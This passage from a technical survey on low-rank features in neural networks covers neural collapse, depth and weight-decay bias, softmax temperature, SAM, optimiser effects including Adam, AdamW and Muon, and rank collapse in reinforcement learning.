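Real networks only approach this state. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) notes that the deepest features usually vary less within each class than those of intermediate layers, but do not collapse exactly. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* argues that inspection of deep networks' features does not support the neural collapse hypothesis. The small spread that remains can raise some estimates of the rank far above K − 1, as in the idealised late layer described earlier. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the features of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 did not collapse on test images, so a rank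 measured on those images could also be well above nine.

### Collapse in earlier layers

This argument can explain why the rank of VGG-19 stays near ten through so many layers only if hidden layers before the last one also collapse. Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, looked for collapse in every hidden layer of a six-layer fully connected network and every convolutional layer of VGG-11 and ResNet-18. They trained the networks on five image data sets with a squared-error loss and measured the features of the training images.

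Most layers collapsed to some degree, and deeper layers usually collapsed more. Variation within classes fell steadily through the early layers and then levelled off, while the angles between class means kept widening through to the last layer. The late layers were therefore mostly moving apart classes that were already compact. CIFAR-100 was the exception. Its within-class variation did not decrease significantly during training, so there is little reason to expect a rank of 99 in the hidden layers of networks trained on it.

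Deeper networks also have more collapsed layers. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) found that, in networks above a certain depth, assigning each example to the nearest class mean separated the classes almost perfectly in all the top layers. The experiments covered fully connected and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

### From compact classes to low-rank weights

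With weight decay, collapse in one layer also limits the rank of the weight matrices after it. When training has settled, the pull of weight decay on a matrix W exactly balances the pull of the data:

γW = −(gradient of the average loss with respect to W),

where γ is the strength of the weight decay. For a single example, this gradient is a column of error signals multiplied by a row of incoming features, so it has rank one. If all the examples of a class arrive with the same features and the same label, they contribute multiples of the same rank-one matrix. The full gradient is then a sum of K such matrices, and W has rank at most K even if the layer has thousands of units.

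Zangrando, Deidda and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias*, extended this to classes that are compact but not single points. They proved that W is within MV/γ of a matrix of rank K or less, where V is the variance within clusters in any earlier layer and M measures how sharply the gradient can curve as the features and labels change. The result applies to fully connected nonlinear networks wherever the gradient of the whole objective is zero, even if the class means are not equally spaced.

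The bound can be loose in practice. Papyan and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0005 on most data sets, and dividing MV by that makes it 2,000 times larger. The proof also requires an activation function that is smoother at zero than ReLU. Zangrando and colleagues proved separately, for a constrained version of the problem, that almost any set of weights that fits the training data has a path to a collapsed solution along which the loss keeps falling, though gradient descent need not follow it.

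### Why weight decay over many layers penalises rank

Most theory of neural collapse uses the unconstrained features model. It replaces the early part of the network with one feature vector per training example, and optimises these vectors directly along with the weights of the last layers. The justification is that a heavily overparameterised network can give its training examples almost any features. Many proofs show that neural collapse is the best possible solution when a single weight matrix follows the features. This result no longer holds in general in the deep version of the model, which has L weight matrices after the features.

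The reason is easiest to see in linear layers. Suppose L matrices multiply to give a matrix with singular values s₁, s₂, and so on. The cheapest way to stretch a direction by sᵢ is to divide the work equally, so that each matrix stretches it by the Lth root of sᵢ. As Wang and Jacot (2024), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in L2-Regularized Linear DNNs*, set out, the smallest possible sum of squared weights is then

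L × (s₁^(2/L) + s₂^(2/L) + …).

The sum in brackets is a power of the Schatten quasi-norm. As L grows, s^(2/L) approaches 1 for every positive s and stays at 0 when s = 0, so the penalty per layer approaches the rank.

The table compares the penalty per layer for two matrices, one with nine singular values of 1 and one with four of 1.5. The squared singular values add up to 9 in both cases.

| Matrices multiplied | Nine singular values of 1 | Four singular values of 1.5 |
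|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 9 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 9 | 4.3 |
| Limit | 9 | 4 |

Weight decay penalises the low-rank and high-rank maps equally when each is a single matrix, but it penalises the high-rank map more than twice as much as the low-rank one when each is a product of ten matrices.

Training may not find the low-rank solution even if that solution has a lower penalty. Wang and Jacot showed that when a network has more than two linear layers, the objective can have many local minima of different rank. They studied matrix completion, in which a network fills in the missing entries of a table. Training on randomly drawn entries could jump from a higher-rank solution to a lower-rank one, but had zero probability of returning if the step size was small enough. They caution that such a jump can take an extremely long time to occur.

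### Five dimensions for ten classes

Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-Rank Bias*, constructed a solution with lower loss than neural collapse in the deep unconstrained features model with ReLU. Each class activates its own pair of groups of units. Five groups form ten pairs, so they can encode ten classes, and the hidden class means then span five dimensions. With r groups, the solution can encode r(r − 1)/2 classes, so the rank grows roughly as √(2K), where K is the number of classes, and is 15 for 105 classes.

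These ranks are uncentred. The model has no biases, and in its version of neural collapse the class means are orthogonal, so they have rank K instead of K − 1. Centring lowers both ranks by one, so for ten classes the comparison is five against ten before centring and four against nine after.

The last hidden layer must still have rank 10 to produce ten separate class scores, and it reaches that rank through the final ReLU. In the construction, this layer has one type of unit for each pair of groups. Up to a common scale, the unit's input is 2 for the three classes that share no group with its pair, 0 for the six that share one, and −2 for the class that has the same pair. The resulting 10 × 10 matrix has rank 5, and ReLU raises the rank to 10 by turning each −2 into 0. Measuring just before the final ReLU would therefore give half the rank found just after it.

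Súkeník and colleagues proved that this solution has a lower total loss than neural collapse if there are at least six classes and four layers, or at least ten classes and three layers. The loss combines squared error with weight decay on every matrix, including the free features. With only two classes or two layers, neural collapse remains optimal. They also proved that the last-layer features of each class still coincide in every optimal solution, so only the arrangement of the class means can differ from neural collapse.

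Gradient descent often found solutions of this kind. In the table, the hidden layers of a fully collapsed network would have an uncentred rank of 10.

| Network | Data | Weight decay | Rank of hidden class means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free features, 4 layers | none (10 classes) | 0.004 | 5 to 8 |
| ResNet-20 with 4 extra layers, decay only on these layers and their input | CIFAR-10 | 0.005 on the layers | 5 to 6 |
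| ResNet-20 with 5 extra layers, ordinary decay | CIFAR-10 | 0.08 | 8 to 9 (third extra layer) |
| ResNet-20 with 5 extra layers, ordinary decay | MNIST | 0.04 | 5 to 7 (third extra layer) |

The main text of the paper gives no cut-off for these ranks, so a difference between 8 and 9 is hard to interpret. The evidence is strongest for MNIST, where one trained network reproduced the theoretical construction. On CIFAR-10, the rank fell below ten only with strong weight decay (0.08, which is 160 times the value Papyan and colleagues used).

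In the free-features model, stronger weight decay lowered the rank, and very weak decay sometimes led back to neural collapse. Wider layers made training much more likely to end in neural collapse, even though that solution has the higher loss. Width had no clear effect in the ResNet experiments, perhaps because it also changes how the parameters are divided between the ResNet and the added layers.

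### Why neural collapse persists

Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, asked why neural collapse is so common even though it can be suboptimal. Their model uses cross-entropy loss and mostly linear layers after the free features. In this model, neural collapse is suboptimal starting from three layers with four classes, or two layers with six classes.

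Their counterexample groups the classes into pairs, such as cat with dog and car with truck, and gives each pair one direction. For a picture of a cat, the cat logit is 1, the dog logit is −1 and all the others are 0. The correct class always has the highest logit, and ten classes need only five directions. They also proved that with enough layers, any arrangement whose rank is higher than the labels require is worse than one of the lowest possible rank.

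A rank of 2 is enough to classify every example correctly, whatever the number of classes. Suppose each class has its own point on a circle centred on the origin, and each example lies at its class's point. If each logit is the inner product between the example and a class's point, every example's highest logit is for its own class. A ten-class task therefore doesn't require nine directions.

Garrod and Keating offer two reasons why training nevertheless ends in neural collapse. First, when weight decay is weak, some collapsed solutions are points where the loss does not curve downwards in any direction, so gradient descent can settle there. Second, collapsed solutions fill more of the space of weights as the layers get wider. The set of weights that produces a given solution has a dimension that grows with width. With K classes, the ratio of this dimension for neural collapse to that for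 a solution of rank r approaches (K − 1)/r as width increases. For ten classes and a rank of 5, the limit is 1.8. Below a certain width, the ratio is less than 1.

The first reason comes from a proof, but the second is a heuristic, because training runs do not necessarily converge more often to a set of larger dimension. The heuristic does fit the experiments with free features, in which neural collapse became more frequent with greater width and with weaker weight decay.

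Low-rank solutions also appeared on real images. Garrod and Keating attached three linear layers to a ResNet-20, applied weight decay only to these layers and their input features, and counted the output's singular values above 10⁻⁶. They found four for MNIST and three for CIFAR-10. With ReLU, the proof that neural collapse is suboptimal requires at least ten classes and five layers, or more classes and four layers, and a technical assumption about the size of the mean.

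### The bottleneck in the middle

In a deep enough network, the cheapest place for the lowest rank is the middle. Jacot (2023), in *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features*, studied the smallest sum of squared weights with which a fully connected network can represent a function f, and expanded it for large depth:

cost = L × R₀(f) + R₁(f) + smaller terms.

R₀ lies between the Jacobian rank and the bottleneck rank, which is the smallest k for which f can be computed from k intermediate numbers. Jacot conjectures that R₀ equals the bottleneck rank. R₁ measures how irregular the function is. Passing k numbers unchanged through one more layer adds k to the squared weight norm, because it takes k singular values of 1. Compressing the input to k numbers and expanding them to the output adds an amount that does not grow with depth. The network with the smallest norm therefore compresses in its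 first few layers, carries k numbers through the middle and expands again near the end.

Jacot proved that when the total cost is close to this minimum, almost every weight matrix has k singular values near 1, while the rest shrink at least as fast as 1/√L. The features of almost every layer are then also approximately k-dimensional, if the solution is not too sensitive to small changes in its weights. Training with a large step size tends to rule out overly sensitive solutions.

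In an experiment on synthetic data with a true rank of 2, Jacot counted the singular values above 0.1 in the middle weight matrix. Shallower networks had a rank of 3, deeper ones 2, and still deeper ones 1. Training failed beyond 25 layers. With L layers, the sum of squared weights was about 3L + 32 for networks of rank 3 and 2L + 34 for those of rank 2, so at ten layers the lower rank reduces the sum by 8. A rank of 1 would reduce it further, but a network with a one-dimensional bottleneck has to fit a single curve through all the training examples. Such a function becomes more irregular as the number of examples grows, and Jacot never saw a network fit the data with too low a rank.

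Súkeník and colleagues found a milder version of this profile. In the five layers they added to the ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10, effective ranks were 8.96, 7.46, 6.88, 7.04 and 7.73, though they do not name the formula in the main text. In VGG-19, by contrast, the threshold rank stays near ten throughout the late layers.

### Depth without weight decay

The low-rank solutions described so far all depend on a penalty on the weights. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) studied linear layers on free features, trained with cross-entropy and no such penalty, and found that depth alone was enough to make neural collapse suboptimal.

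Cross-entropy has an effect similar to weight decay even when no weight decay is applied. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up the weights always lowers the loss further, so the weights grow without limit and only their direction can converge. Earlier work on gradient descent implies that any direction they converge to is a stationary point of the problem of minimising the sum of squared weights while keeping each correct logit at least 1 above the others.

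Low-rank matrices have an advantage here because they lose less size when multiplied. The logits are the product of L weight matrices and the feature matrix, L + 1 factors in all, and in the limit these factors have the same singular values up to scale. Measure the size of a matrix by its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared singular values, and scale every factor to norm 1. If a factor has r equal singular values, each is 1/√r. The product then has r singular values of r^(−(L+1)/2), and its norm is r^(−L/2). Neural collapse has r = K − 1, so the ratio of its logit norm to that of a solution of rank r is

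((K − 1)/r)^(−L/2).

For ten classes, a rank of 3 and four layers, the ratio is (9/3)⁻² = 1/9, so neural collapse produces one ninth of the logit norm of the rank-3 solution at the same weight norm. With eight layers, the ratio is 1/81.

Using fewer dimensions makes the logits larger but also crowds the classes together, so the relevant measure is the margin, the smallest gap between a correct logit and any other. For ten classes, the table gives the margin relative to neural collapse with weights of the same size, calculated from the formula above and the geometry of each arrangement.

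| Layers after the features | Neural collapse (rank 9) | Five pairs (rank 5) | Circle (rank 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.17 | 1.64 |
| 8 | 1 | 7.04 | 33.2 |

With one layer, neural collapse works best because of its wide angles. The pairs start to outperform it at two layers and the circle at four. By eight layers, the circle is much better than both, although neighbouring classes are only 36 degrees apart. Garrod and colleagues proved that neural collapse is suboptimal with two layers and at least six classes, or with at least three layers and at least four classes. It remains a local optimum, so training can still end there.

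They proved that, in the limit of infinite depth, the best arrangement is the circle, with the classes evenly spaced. The theorem applies when there are more than two classes and the layers are at least as wide as the number of classes. It compares only solutions in which the examples of each class coincide, all features have the same length, and the logit matrix, with one column kept per class, is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. In simulations with ten layers, the runs that reached rank 2 formed regular polygons, though a small weight decay had helped them converge before it was switched off.

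The circle is an example of a softmax code, the arrangement with the largest margin when a network is too narrow for neural collapse. A last hidden layer with two units limits the features to two dimensions, but depth can lead to the same arrangement in a layer wide enough for neural collapse. With four layers, solutions of various ranks had margins that closely matched those of single-layer networks with as many units as the solution's rank, which suggests that these solutions are softmax codes too.

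For two classes, K − 1 is 1. In this case, Le and Jegelka (2022), in *Training Invariances and the Low-Rank Phenomenon*, proved that linear layers at the end of a ReLU network have a low-rank bias without weight decay if the network's weights grow without limit. They also showed that the result does not extend to ReLU layers in general.

### Early growth and the effect of width

The limit describes where training would end after an extremely long time. Garrod and colleagues also analysed the start of training, using special initial weights that leave only the singular values of the logits free to change. While these values are small, each grows at a rate of about a^(2L/(L+1)), where a is its current size and L is the number of layers. With one layer the exponent is 1, so all the values grow in the same proportion. With three layers it is 1.5, and a value four times as large as another grows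 twice as fast in relative terms, so small initial differences become large before the logits are big enough to fit the labels.

Great width counteracts this by making the initial differences small. Garrod and colleagues proved that in a very wide network with small random weights, the logits first move equally strongly in all K − 1 directions of neural collapse. They can then grow large enough for neural collapse to be stable before inequalities between the directions build up. Width therefore tends to raise the rank and depth to lower it, much as in products of random matrices.

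Chance can decide which of the two outcomes occurs. In the free-features model with ten classes, three layers and a width of 100, one run ended with an entropy rank of 8.9, computed from the singular values of the class-mean logits, and another ended with 4.3.

Garrod and colleagues trained ResNet-20 networks on real images, with one to eight extra ReLU layers of width 50 and no weight decay. The entropy rank of the class-mean logits was about nine with one extra layer and fell as they added more. The fall was steeper on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. With three extra layers, increasing the width from 50 to 200 generally raised the rank.

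### How far the models are from real networks

The image experiments use networks built to resemble the theory, with a stack of fully connected layers on top of a ResNet-20. The low ranks appear in that stack or in the logits, and the experiments do not measure the late convolutional layers of VGG-19. Training is also unusually long. Garrod and colleagues trained for 4,000 epochs on MNIST and 5,000 on CIFAR-10, so their results do not explain the early drop in VGG-19's rank, which may come from the scale of the logits.

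The unconstrained features model treats features as free variables, so it also leaves out the input data. MNIST and CIFAR-10 are the same problem in this model, since both have ten balanced classes. In real networks, the two datasets gave different ranks, and which rank was higher varied between studies. Low-rank solutions were harder to reach on CIFAR-10 when Súkeník and colleagues used ordinary weight decay and when Garrod and colleagues used none, but Garrod and Keating found a slightly lower rank for CIFAR-10 than for MNIST. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* argues that unconstrained features models are too idealised to capture how collapse builds up from layer to layer, and proposes keeping the features near fixed starting values instead.

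Skip connections may change the result altogether. Most of the networks in which Papyan and colleagues found neural collapse had skip connections or DenseNet's similar ones, and Garrod and colleagues point out that VGG, which has neither, showed the weakest convergence. They also cite a 2025 paper by Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli titled "Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers". If that is right, solutions with fewer than K − 1 directions occur mainly in networks without such connections.

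## How softmax scale, step size and optimiser move the rank

If low rank is a training artefact, changing one training setting should change the rank of the same network on the same data. Softmax temperature is a convenient setting to test because it only rescales the logits that enter the loss. Softmax divides every logit by the temperature T before taking exponentials. At T = 100, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give almost equal probabilities of 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330.

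In *Unpacking Softmax*, Masarczyk and colleagues found that training at a high temperature can push the rank of the logits far below K − 1, the rank under neural collapse. They call this rank-deficit bias. It also appears in networks that start with small logits, since logits that start 100 times smaller give the same initial probabilities as logits divided by a temperature of 100.

### From small logits to low-rank features

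When all the scaled logits are close to zero, every class gets nearly the same probability, and the loss on each example is close to ln K for K classes, or about 4.6 for 100. The loss can fall only if the logits grow. The logits of a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100 grew much faster at a high temperature than at the usual one.

The logits are the product of the last weight matrix and the features that enter it. They can grow because the singular values of either matrix grow, or because the two matrices align, so that the weights most strongly stretch the directions in which the features already vary most. Suppose both matrices have singular values of 2 and 1. If their strongest directions line up, the product has singular values of 4 and 1 and a Frobenius norm of about 4.1. If the strongest direction of each lines up with the weakest of the other, the product has singular values of 2 and 2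 and a norm of about 2.8. Alignment therefore makes the logits larger without any growth in the weights, but it also makes their singular values less even.

Masarczyk and colleagues trained an eight-layer fully connected network on CIFAR-10 without momentum or weight decay, and compared the 15 leading singular directions of each layer's weights with those of its incoming features. At a high temperature, the leading directions aligned early in training. Around epoch 8, two more singular values of the features began to grow as their directions aligned, while most of the other directions stayed nearly perpendicular. At the usual temperature, the directions barely aligned.

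The threshold rank of the features dropped sharply as the largest singular value grew. Part of this drop may come from the estimator, because its cut-off rises with that value.

Low-rank features then restrict what the next layer can learn. The gradient for a layer's weights is a matrix of error signals multiplied by the incoming features, so its rank cannot exceed that of the features. If the features span three directions, each training step changes a 2,048 × 2,048 weight matrix by a matrix of rank at most 3, and no step can make the layer respond to a direction missing from its input. These updates strengthen the same few directions again. The bound applies to exact rank, but the measured threshold ranks of features and gradients also collapsed together in the deeper layers at a high temperature.

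Under the growth law that Garrod and colleagues derived for linear layers, large singular values of the logits outgrow small ones, which is why the starting size matters so much. Suppose two of these values start at 0.001 and 0.0008 in a three-layer network. When the larger reaches 0.1, the smaller is only 21% as large. If both start 100 times smaller, the smaller is just 0.6% as large at that point.

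Garrod and colleagues also calculated when this divergence stops. With L layers, the equal singular values of neural collapse become a stable direction once their sum exceeds (K − 1)(L − 1)/(L + 1), which is 7.5 for 16 classes and three layers. A temperature of T multiplies this threshold by T, so inequalities between the singular values have longer to build up. The calculation assumes free features and special initial weights, but its result agrees with the experiments on real networks.

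### Logit ranks at low and high temperature

Masarczyk and colleagues measured the rank of the logits by counting the singular values above PyTorch's default cut-off. In float32, this is about 0.6% of the largest singular value for 50,000 examples, and 1.2% for the 100,000 they used from ImageNet-1k, the full 1,000-class data set. The table also shows how far through the network, as a share of its depth, a linear probe first reached 99% of the last layer's accuracy. This share was 100% for every network in the table when it started with logits of the usual size.

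| Network | Data set | Logit rank, usual logits | Logit rank, small logits | Probe depth, small logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 9 | 9 | 67% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 99 | 59 | 83% |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 99 | 72 | 68% |
| ResNet-34 | ImageNet-100 | 99 | 42 | 85% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-100 | 99 | 27 | 78% |
| ResNet-34 | ImageNet-1k | 512 | 122 | 82% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k | 947 | 128 | 78% |

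ResNet-34's rank of 512 on ImageNet-1k is the most its 512-unit last hidden layer allows.

With ten classes, the logit rank of ResNet-18 stayed at nine at every temperature T from 1 to 1,000, although the classes became easy to separate at an earlier layer. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, its rank fell slightly from 99 at T = 10 to 94 at T = 100, then steeply to 57 at T = 200. The exact values are uncertain, since ResNet-34 has a rank of 61 at T = 200 in this more detailed series but 72 in the main results.

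Interpreting low rank as an artefact also requires accuracy to stay the same. Masarczyk and colleagues describe the final accuracies as comparable in some cases, but they show them in plots rather than tables, so small losses are hard to rule out. Accuracy on out-of-distribution data fell in the last layers.

The CIFAR comparisons isolate the effect of temperature better than the ImageNet ones, because the CIFAR networks at both temperatures used the same hyperparameters. On ImageNet, the experimenters also changed the learning rate and the number of epochs to make up for slower training. Even on CIFAR, temperature changes more than the starting probabilities, because it also divides the gradient with respect to the raw logits by T. With plain gradient descent, this shortens the early steps.

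The effect does not require cross-entropy. With a squared-error loss on the softmax probabilities, a high temperature still lowered ResNet-34's logit rank on CIFAR-100, but only from 99 to 95.

### Why softmax can work with so few directions

A classifier for 100 classes has to produce 100 different probability patterns, which together form a matrix of rank 100. Logits of much lower rank can produce them because the exponential in softmax is nonlinear. For example, the logits (1, 0, −1), (0, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 1) lie on one line, so they form a matrix of rank 1. Their probabilities are about (0.67, 0.24, 0.09), (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) and (0.09, 0.24, 0.67), which form a matrix of rank 3.

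How much softmax raises the rank depends on the size of the logits. When the logits are very small, softmax is almost linear and adds at most one strong direction. Masarczyk and colleagues multiplied random matrices of rank 1 to 5 by larger and larger constants. This left the rank of the matrices unchanged, but the threshold rank after softmax rose. In the ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100 at a high temperature, the rank after softmax also jumped when the logits grew, while the rank before softmax stayed low.

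A rank of 1 is still too low for more than two classes. On a line through the origin, one class has the highest logit on one side and another class has it on the other, so a third class never has the highest logit. Two directions are enough for any number of classes, as in the circle example in the previous section. Masarczyk and colleagues similarly proved that, for random points on a circle, softmax gives nearly all the probability to the correct class if the logits are large enough.

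Separating many classes with only two directions would require very large logits. With ten evenly spaced classes, the correct logit has to be about 28 to give a probability of 99%. With 100 classes, neighbours are only 3.6 degrees apart, and the correct logit has to be about 2,700. This may help explain why the trained networks stopped at ranks of 27 or more on the 100-class data sets.

### Initial weights, architecture and normalisation

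Other settings can affect the rank in the same way as the softmax temperature. In the eight-layer fully connected network, smaller random initial weights produced smaller initial logits and a lower final rank in the last hidden layer. When Masarczyk and colleagues adjusted the temperature to give every initialisation the same logit norm, the final ranks were nearly the same.

Adjusting the temperature worked in only one direction. Lowering it could not prevent rank collapse in networks with very small initial weights, because their features were already low-rank before training and produced low-rank gradients from the first step. Layer normalisation did prevent the collapse, even when the initial logits were small.

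These results suggest that the early drop in VGG-19 occurs because its initial logits are orders of magnitude smaller than those of the ResNets, so even at T = 1 it behaves like a network trained at a high temperature. On CIFAR-100, its logit rank was 74 at T = 1 and 45 at T = 100, but its probes levelled off at 53% of the depth at both temperatures. On CIFAR-10, lowering the temperature to match ResNet-18's initial logit norm moved the collapse to deeper layers. The two networks still learned different solutions, so logit size explains only part of the difference between them.

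The subtitle of the 2026 version of *Unpacking Softmax* reflects this broader account: Masarczyk and colleagues replaced "Temperature" with "Logits Norm".

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Training with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) can also lower the rank in the middle of a network. SAM looks for weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. At each step it moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights.

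Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features*, measured the variance rank at 99% in the third of a ResNet-18's four groups of blocks, using 10,240 training images. They chose the third group because the rank in the last group fell to about the number of classes even without SAM. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the rank fell steadily as ρ increased, while test error fell at first and then rose.

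The table shows this pattern for ASAM, a variant of SAM, in a smaller ResNet trained on CIFAR-10.

| ρ | Test error | Variance rank, 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.29% | 5,048 |
| 0.5 | 6.53% | 4,801 |
| 1 | 6.38% | 4,699 |
| 2 | 7.12% | 4,578 |
| 4 | 10.64% | 4,383 |

The lowest rank belongs to the least accurate network. The whole fall is also only 13%, far from a collapse to ten directions.

In large vision transformers trained on ImageNet-1k, SAM's effect was often stronger in the middle of the network than at the end. In one ViT-L/16, SAM lowered the variance rank at 99% from 387 to 250 halfway through the network, and from 903 to 820 at the last block. The one exception to the general fall was in an MLP-Mixer, a network built from fully connected layers, where the rank three quarters of the way through rose from 301 to 477.

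Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) lowers the rank partly by switching units off. To a first approximation, it adds ρ times the length of the gradient to the loss. In a two-layer ReLU network with a squared-error loss, that length grows with the units' outputs, so each step pushes down the input of every active unit. The push is proportional to the unit's output and to the square root of the loss, so it is strongest early in training. A unit that isn't needed to fit the data can end up with a negative input on every training example. Its output and gradient are then zero, and its column of the feature matrix no longer contributes to the rank.

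Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this by training a 100-unit network to imitate a three-unit one from 20 examples. SAM lowered the variance rank at 99.99% from 19 to 4, and at the largest ρ only 10 of the 100 units were ever active. The weights grew with ρ, whereas weight decay shrinks them.

Switched-off units explain less of the drop in rank in deep networks. In the last group of blocks of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, 77% of the units were active at ρ = 0.6, compared with 100% without SAM, but the rank and the number of active units did not always change together. In a vision transformer, the number of active units did not fall, and the lower rank came mainly from attention layers, which added fewer new directions as ρ increased.

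Because SAM lowers both rank and test error, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether the low rank caused the improvement. They trained an image encoder and a text encoder to match pictures with captions, and passed the last layer of each through a narrow linear bottleneck. With the bottleneck, retrieval error fell from 23.3% to 22.7% in one matching direction and rose from 22.2% to 22.9% in the other, whereas SAM reduced these errors by 4.7 and 3.0 percentage points. On this task, low rank was a side effect of SAM rather than the source of its benefit, although a bottleneck in earlier layers might have acted differently.

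### Learning rate, batch size and weight decay

Andriushchenko and colleagues found that a large initial learning rate lowers the rank early in training, with or without SAM. In their ResNet-18, the variance rank of the third group of blocks dropped suddenly at the start and then rose gradually. A rank measured after a few epochs could therefore be well below the final one.

There is less evidence on batch size. SAM lowered the rank with batches of 512 and 1,024 images as well as 256, so its effect is not limited to small batches, but the comparison was not designed to isolate the effect of batch size.

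The way an optimiser applies weight decay also affects how compact the classes become. Adam rescales each parameter's step by the typical size of its gradient. The original version of Adam includes weight decay in the gradient it rescales, whereas AdamW shrinks the weights separately. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared these and four other optimisers in 3,888 training runs on small image classifiers. Neural collapse emerged with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which steps along the gradient of one batch at a time, but not with AdamW.

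The experiments comparing Adam and AdamW measured neural collapse, not rank, and the effect on rank may be small. In a ResNet-9 trained on Fashion-MNIST, the final measure of within-class variation was 0.04 with Adam and 0.20 with AdamW, but even AdamW's value was 97% below its starting point. Another measure, the size of the sum of the classifier's weight vectors, has a clearer link to rank. Under neural collapse this sum is zero, so without biases the ten logits can vary in only nine directions. With AdamW the sum grew during training, which allows a tenth direction, in which every logit changes by the same amount. Such a change leaves the softmax probabilities the same, so an optimiser could raise the rank of the logits without changing any prediction.

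Momentum, which adds past gradients to the current one, also changed the geometry. Zhao and colleagues report that two runs, with momentum of 0.7 and 0.9, reached almost the same training loss but collapsed to clearly different degrees.

### Muon and the difference between features and weights

Muon, a newer optimiser now common in training large language models, sets all the non-zero singular values of each weight matrix's gradient to 1. If a gradient has singular values of 10 and 1, SGD moves the weights ten times as far along the first direction as along the second, while Muon moves them equally far along both. This gives weak directions a better chance to develop.

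In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculated the entropy rank of the features from their squared singular values. The table gives the average over 12 layers for a small vision transformer trained on ImageNet-1k and for GPT-2, a small language model.

| Optimiser | Vision transformer | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.86 | 11.12 |
| SGD | 3.39 | not trained |
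| Muon | 6.88 | 16.00 |

Ruan and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each optimiser and kept the architecture, data and training budget fixed. Training with SGD produced a higher rank than training with Muon in layers 7 to 10 of the vision transformer, so Muon's rank was not the highest everywhere. They also proved that Muon reaches a higher rank than Adam or gradient descent at the same training loss in a one-layer linear classifier whose classes fall into related groups.

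The vision transformer trained with Adam may use more than two directions even though its average entropy rank is below 2. The formula has no centring step, so a large mean could dominate the squared singular values, as could a few units with extreme values. Part of Muon's advantage might then come from weakening one dominant direction. Networks trained with Muon also transferred better to new tasks, so the change in rank accompanied a change in performance.

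Results for gradients and weights should be considered separately. In ordinary four-layer networks, *Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment* (2026) found that the effective rank of the gradients was only 5–16% higher with Muon than with AdamW, and most of these differences were not statistically significant. The increase was much larger, up to 277%, in networks that use random projections of the error signals instead of the exact signals. In those networks, the rank of the gradients had collapsed under AdamW.

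*Muonᵖ* (2026) reports that the entropy rank of the weights, calculated from unsquared singular values, falls slowly during training with Muon and much faster with a variant that keeps some of the differences between the gradient's singular values. High-rank weights can still produce low-rank features. For example, a 512 × 512 identity matrix has full rank, but if its input varies in only ten directions, so does its output before the activation function.

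## Rank collapse in reinforcement learning and under changing data

In the image classifiers of the previous section, changing the temperature or optimiser could lower the rank with little effect on test accuracy. Researchers first treated low rank as a fault in reinforcement learning, where agents whose features lost rank often earned lower scores. These agents' training targets keep changing, so features that suit the current targets may be too narrow for later ones.

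### Learning from moving targets

A reinforcement learning agent observes a state, such as a frame of a video game, chooses an action and receives a reward. Value-based agents, such as the deep Q-network (DQN), learn a function Q(s, a) that estimates the total future reward after action a in state s, with each later step discounted by a factor γ. The training target for Q(s, a) is

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

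where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. Bootstrapping is this use of a network's own estimates as targets. With r = 1, γ = 0.99 and a best next value of 10, the target is 10.9. If training later raises that next value to 12, the target for the same experience becomes 12.88.

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tracked srank in the last hidden layer. Srank is the number of largest singular values needed to reach 99% of the sum of them all. In offline training, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience, srank fell after an initial learning period. On Atari games it ended between 20 and 100 in a layer of 512 units. That is very low for this estimator, which gives 503 for the idealised late layer with only nine strong directions. Scores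 generally worsened as srank fell, and a data set four times larger did not prevent the fall.

Online agents, which collect new experience as they learn, showed the same pattern when they made more updates per step. A DQN normally makes one update for every four steps in an Atari game. When it updated more often, srank fell earlier and scores were worse. This is a practical problem because extra updates are the obvious way to learn more from limited experience.

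Kumar and colleagues used gridworlds, small environments whose optimal values can be calculated exactly, to study how low rank might do harm. As the rank collapsed, the best linear fit from the features to the optimal values got steadily worse, because the features had lost directions needed to approximate those values well.

### Why bootstrapping might lower the rank

Kumar and colleagues found that the rank still collapsed when they trained a new network on each round of targets, so weights left over from earlier rounds were not the cause. It also collapsed when the network only had to evaluate one fixed policy, but not when they replaced the bootstrapped targets with the total rewards recorded from each step onward.

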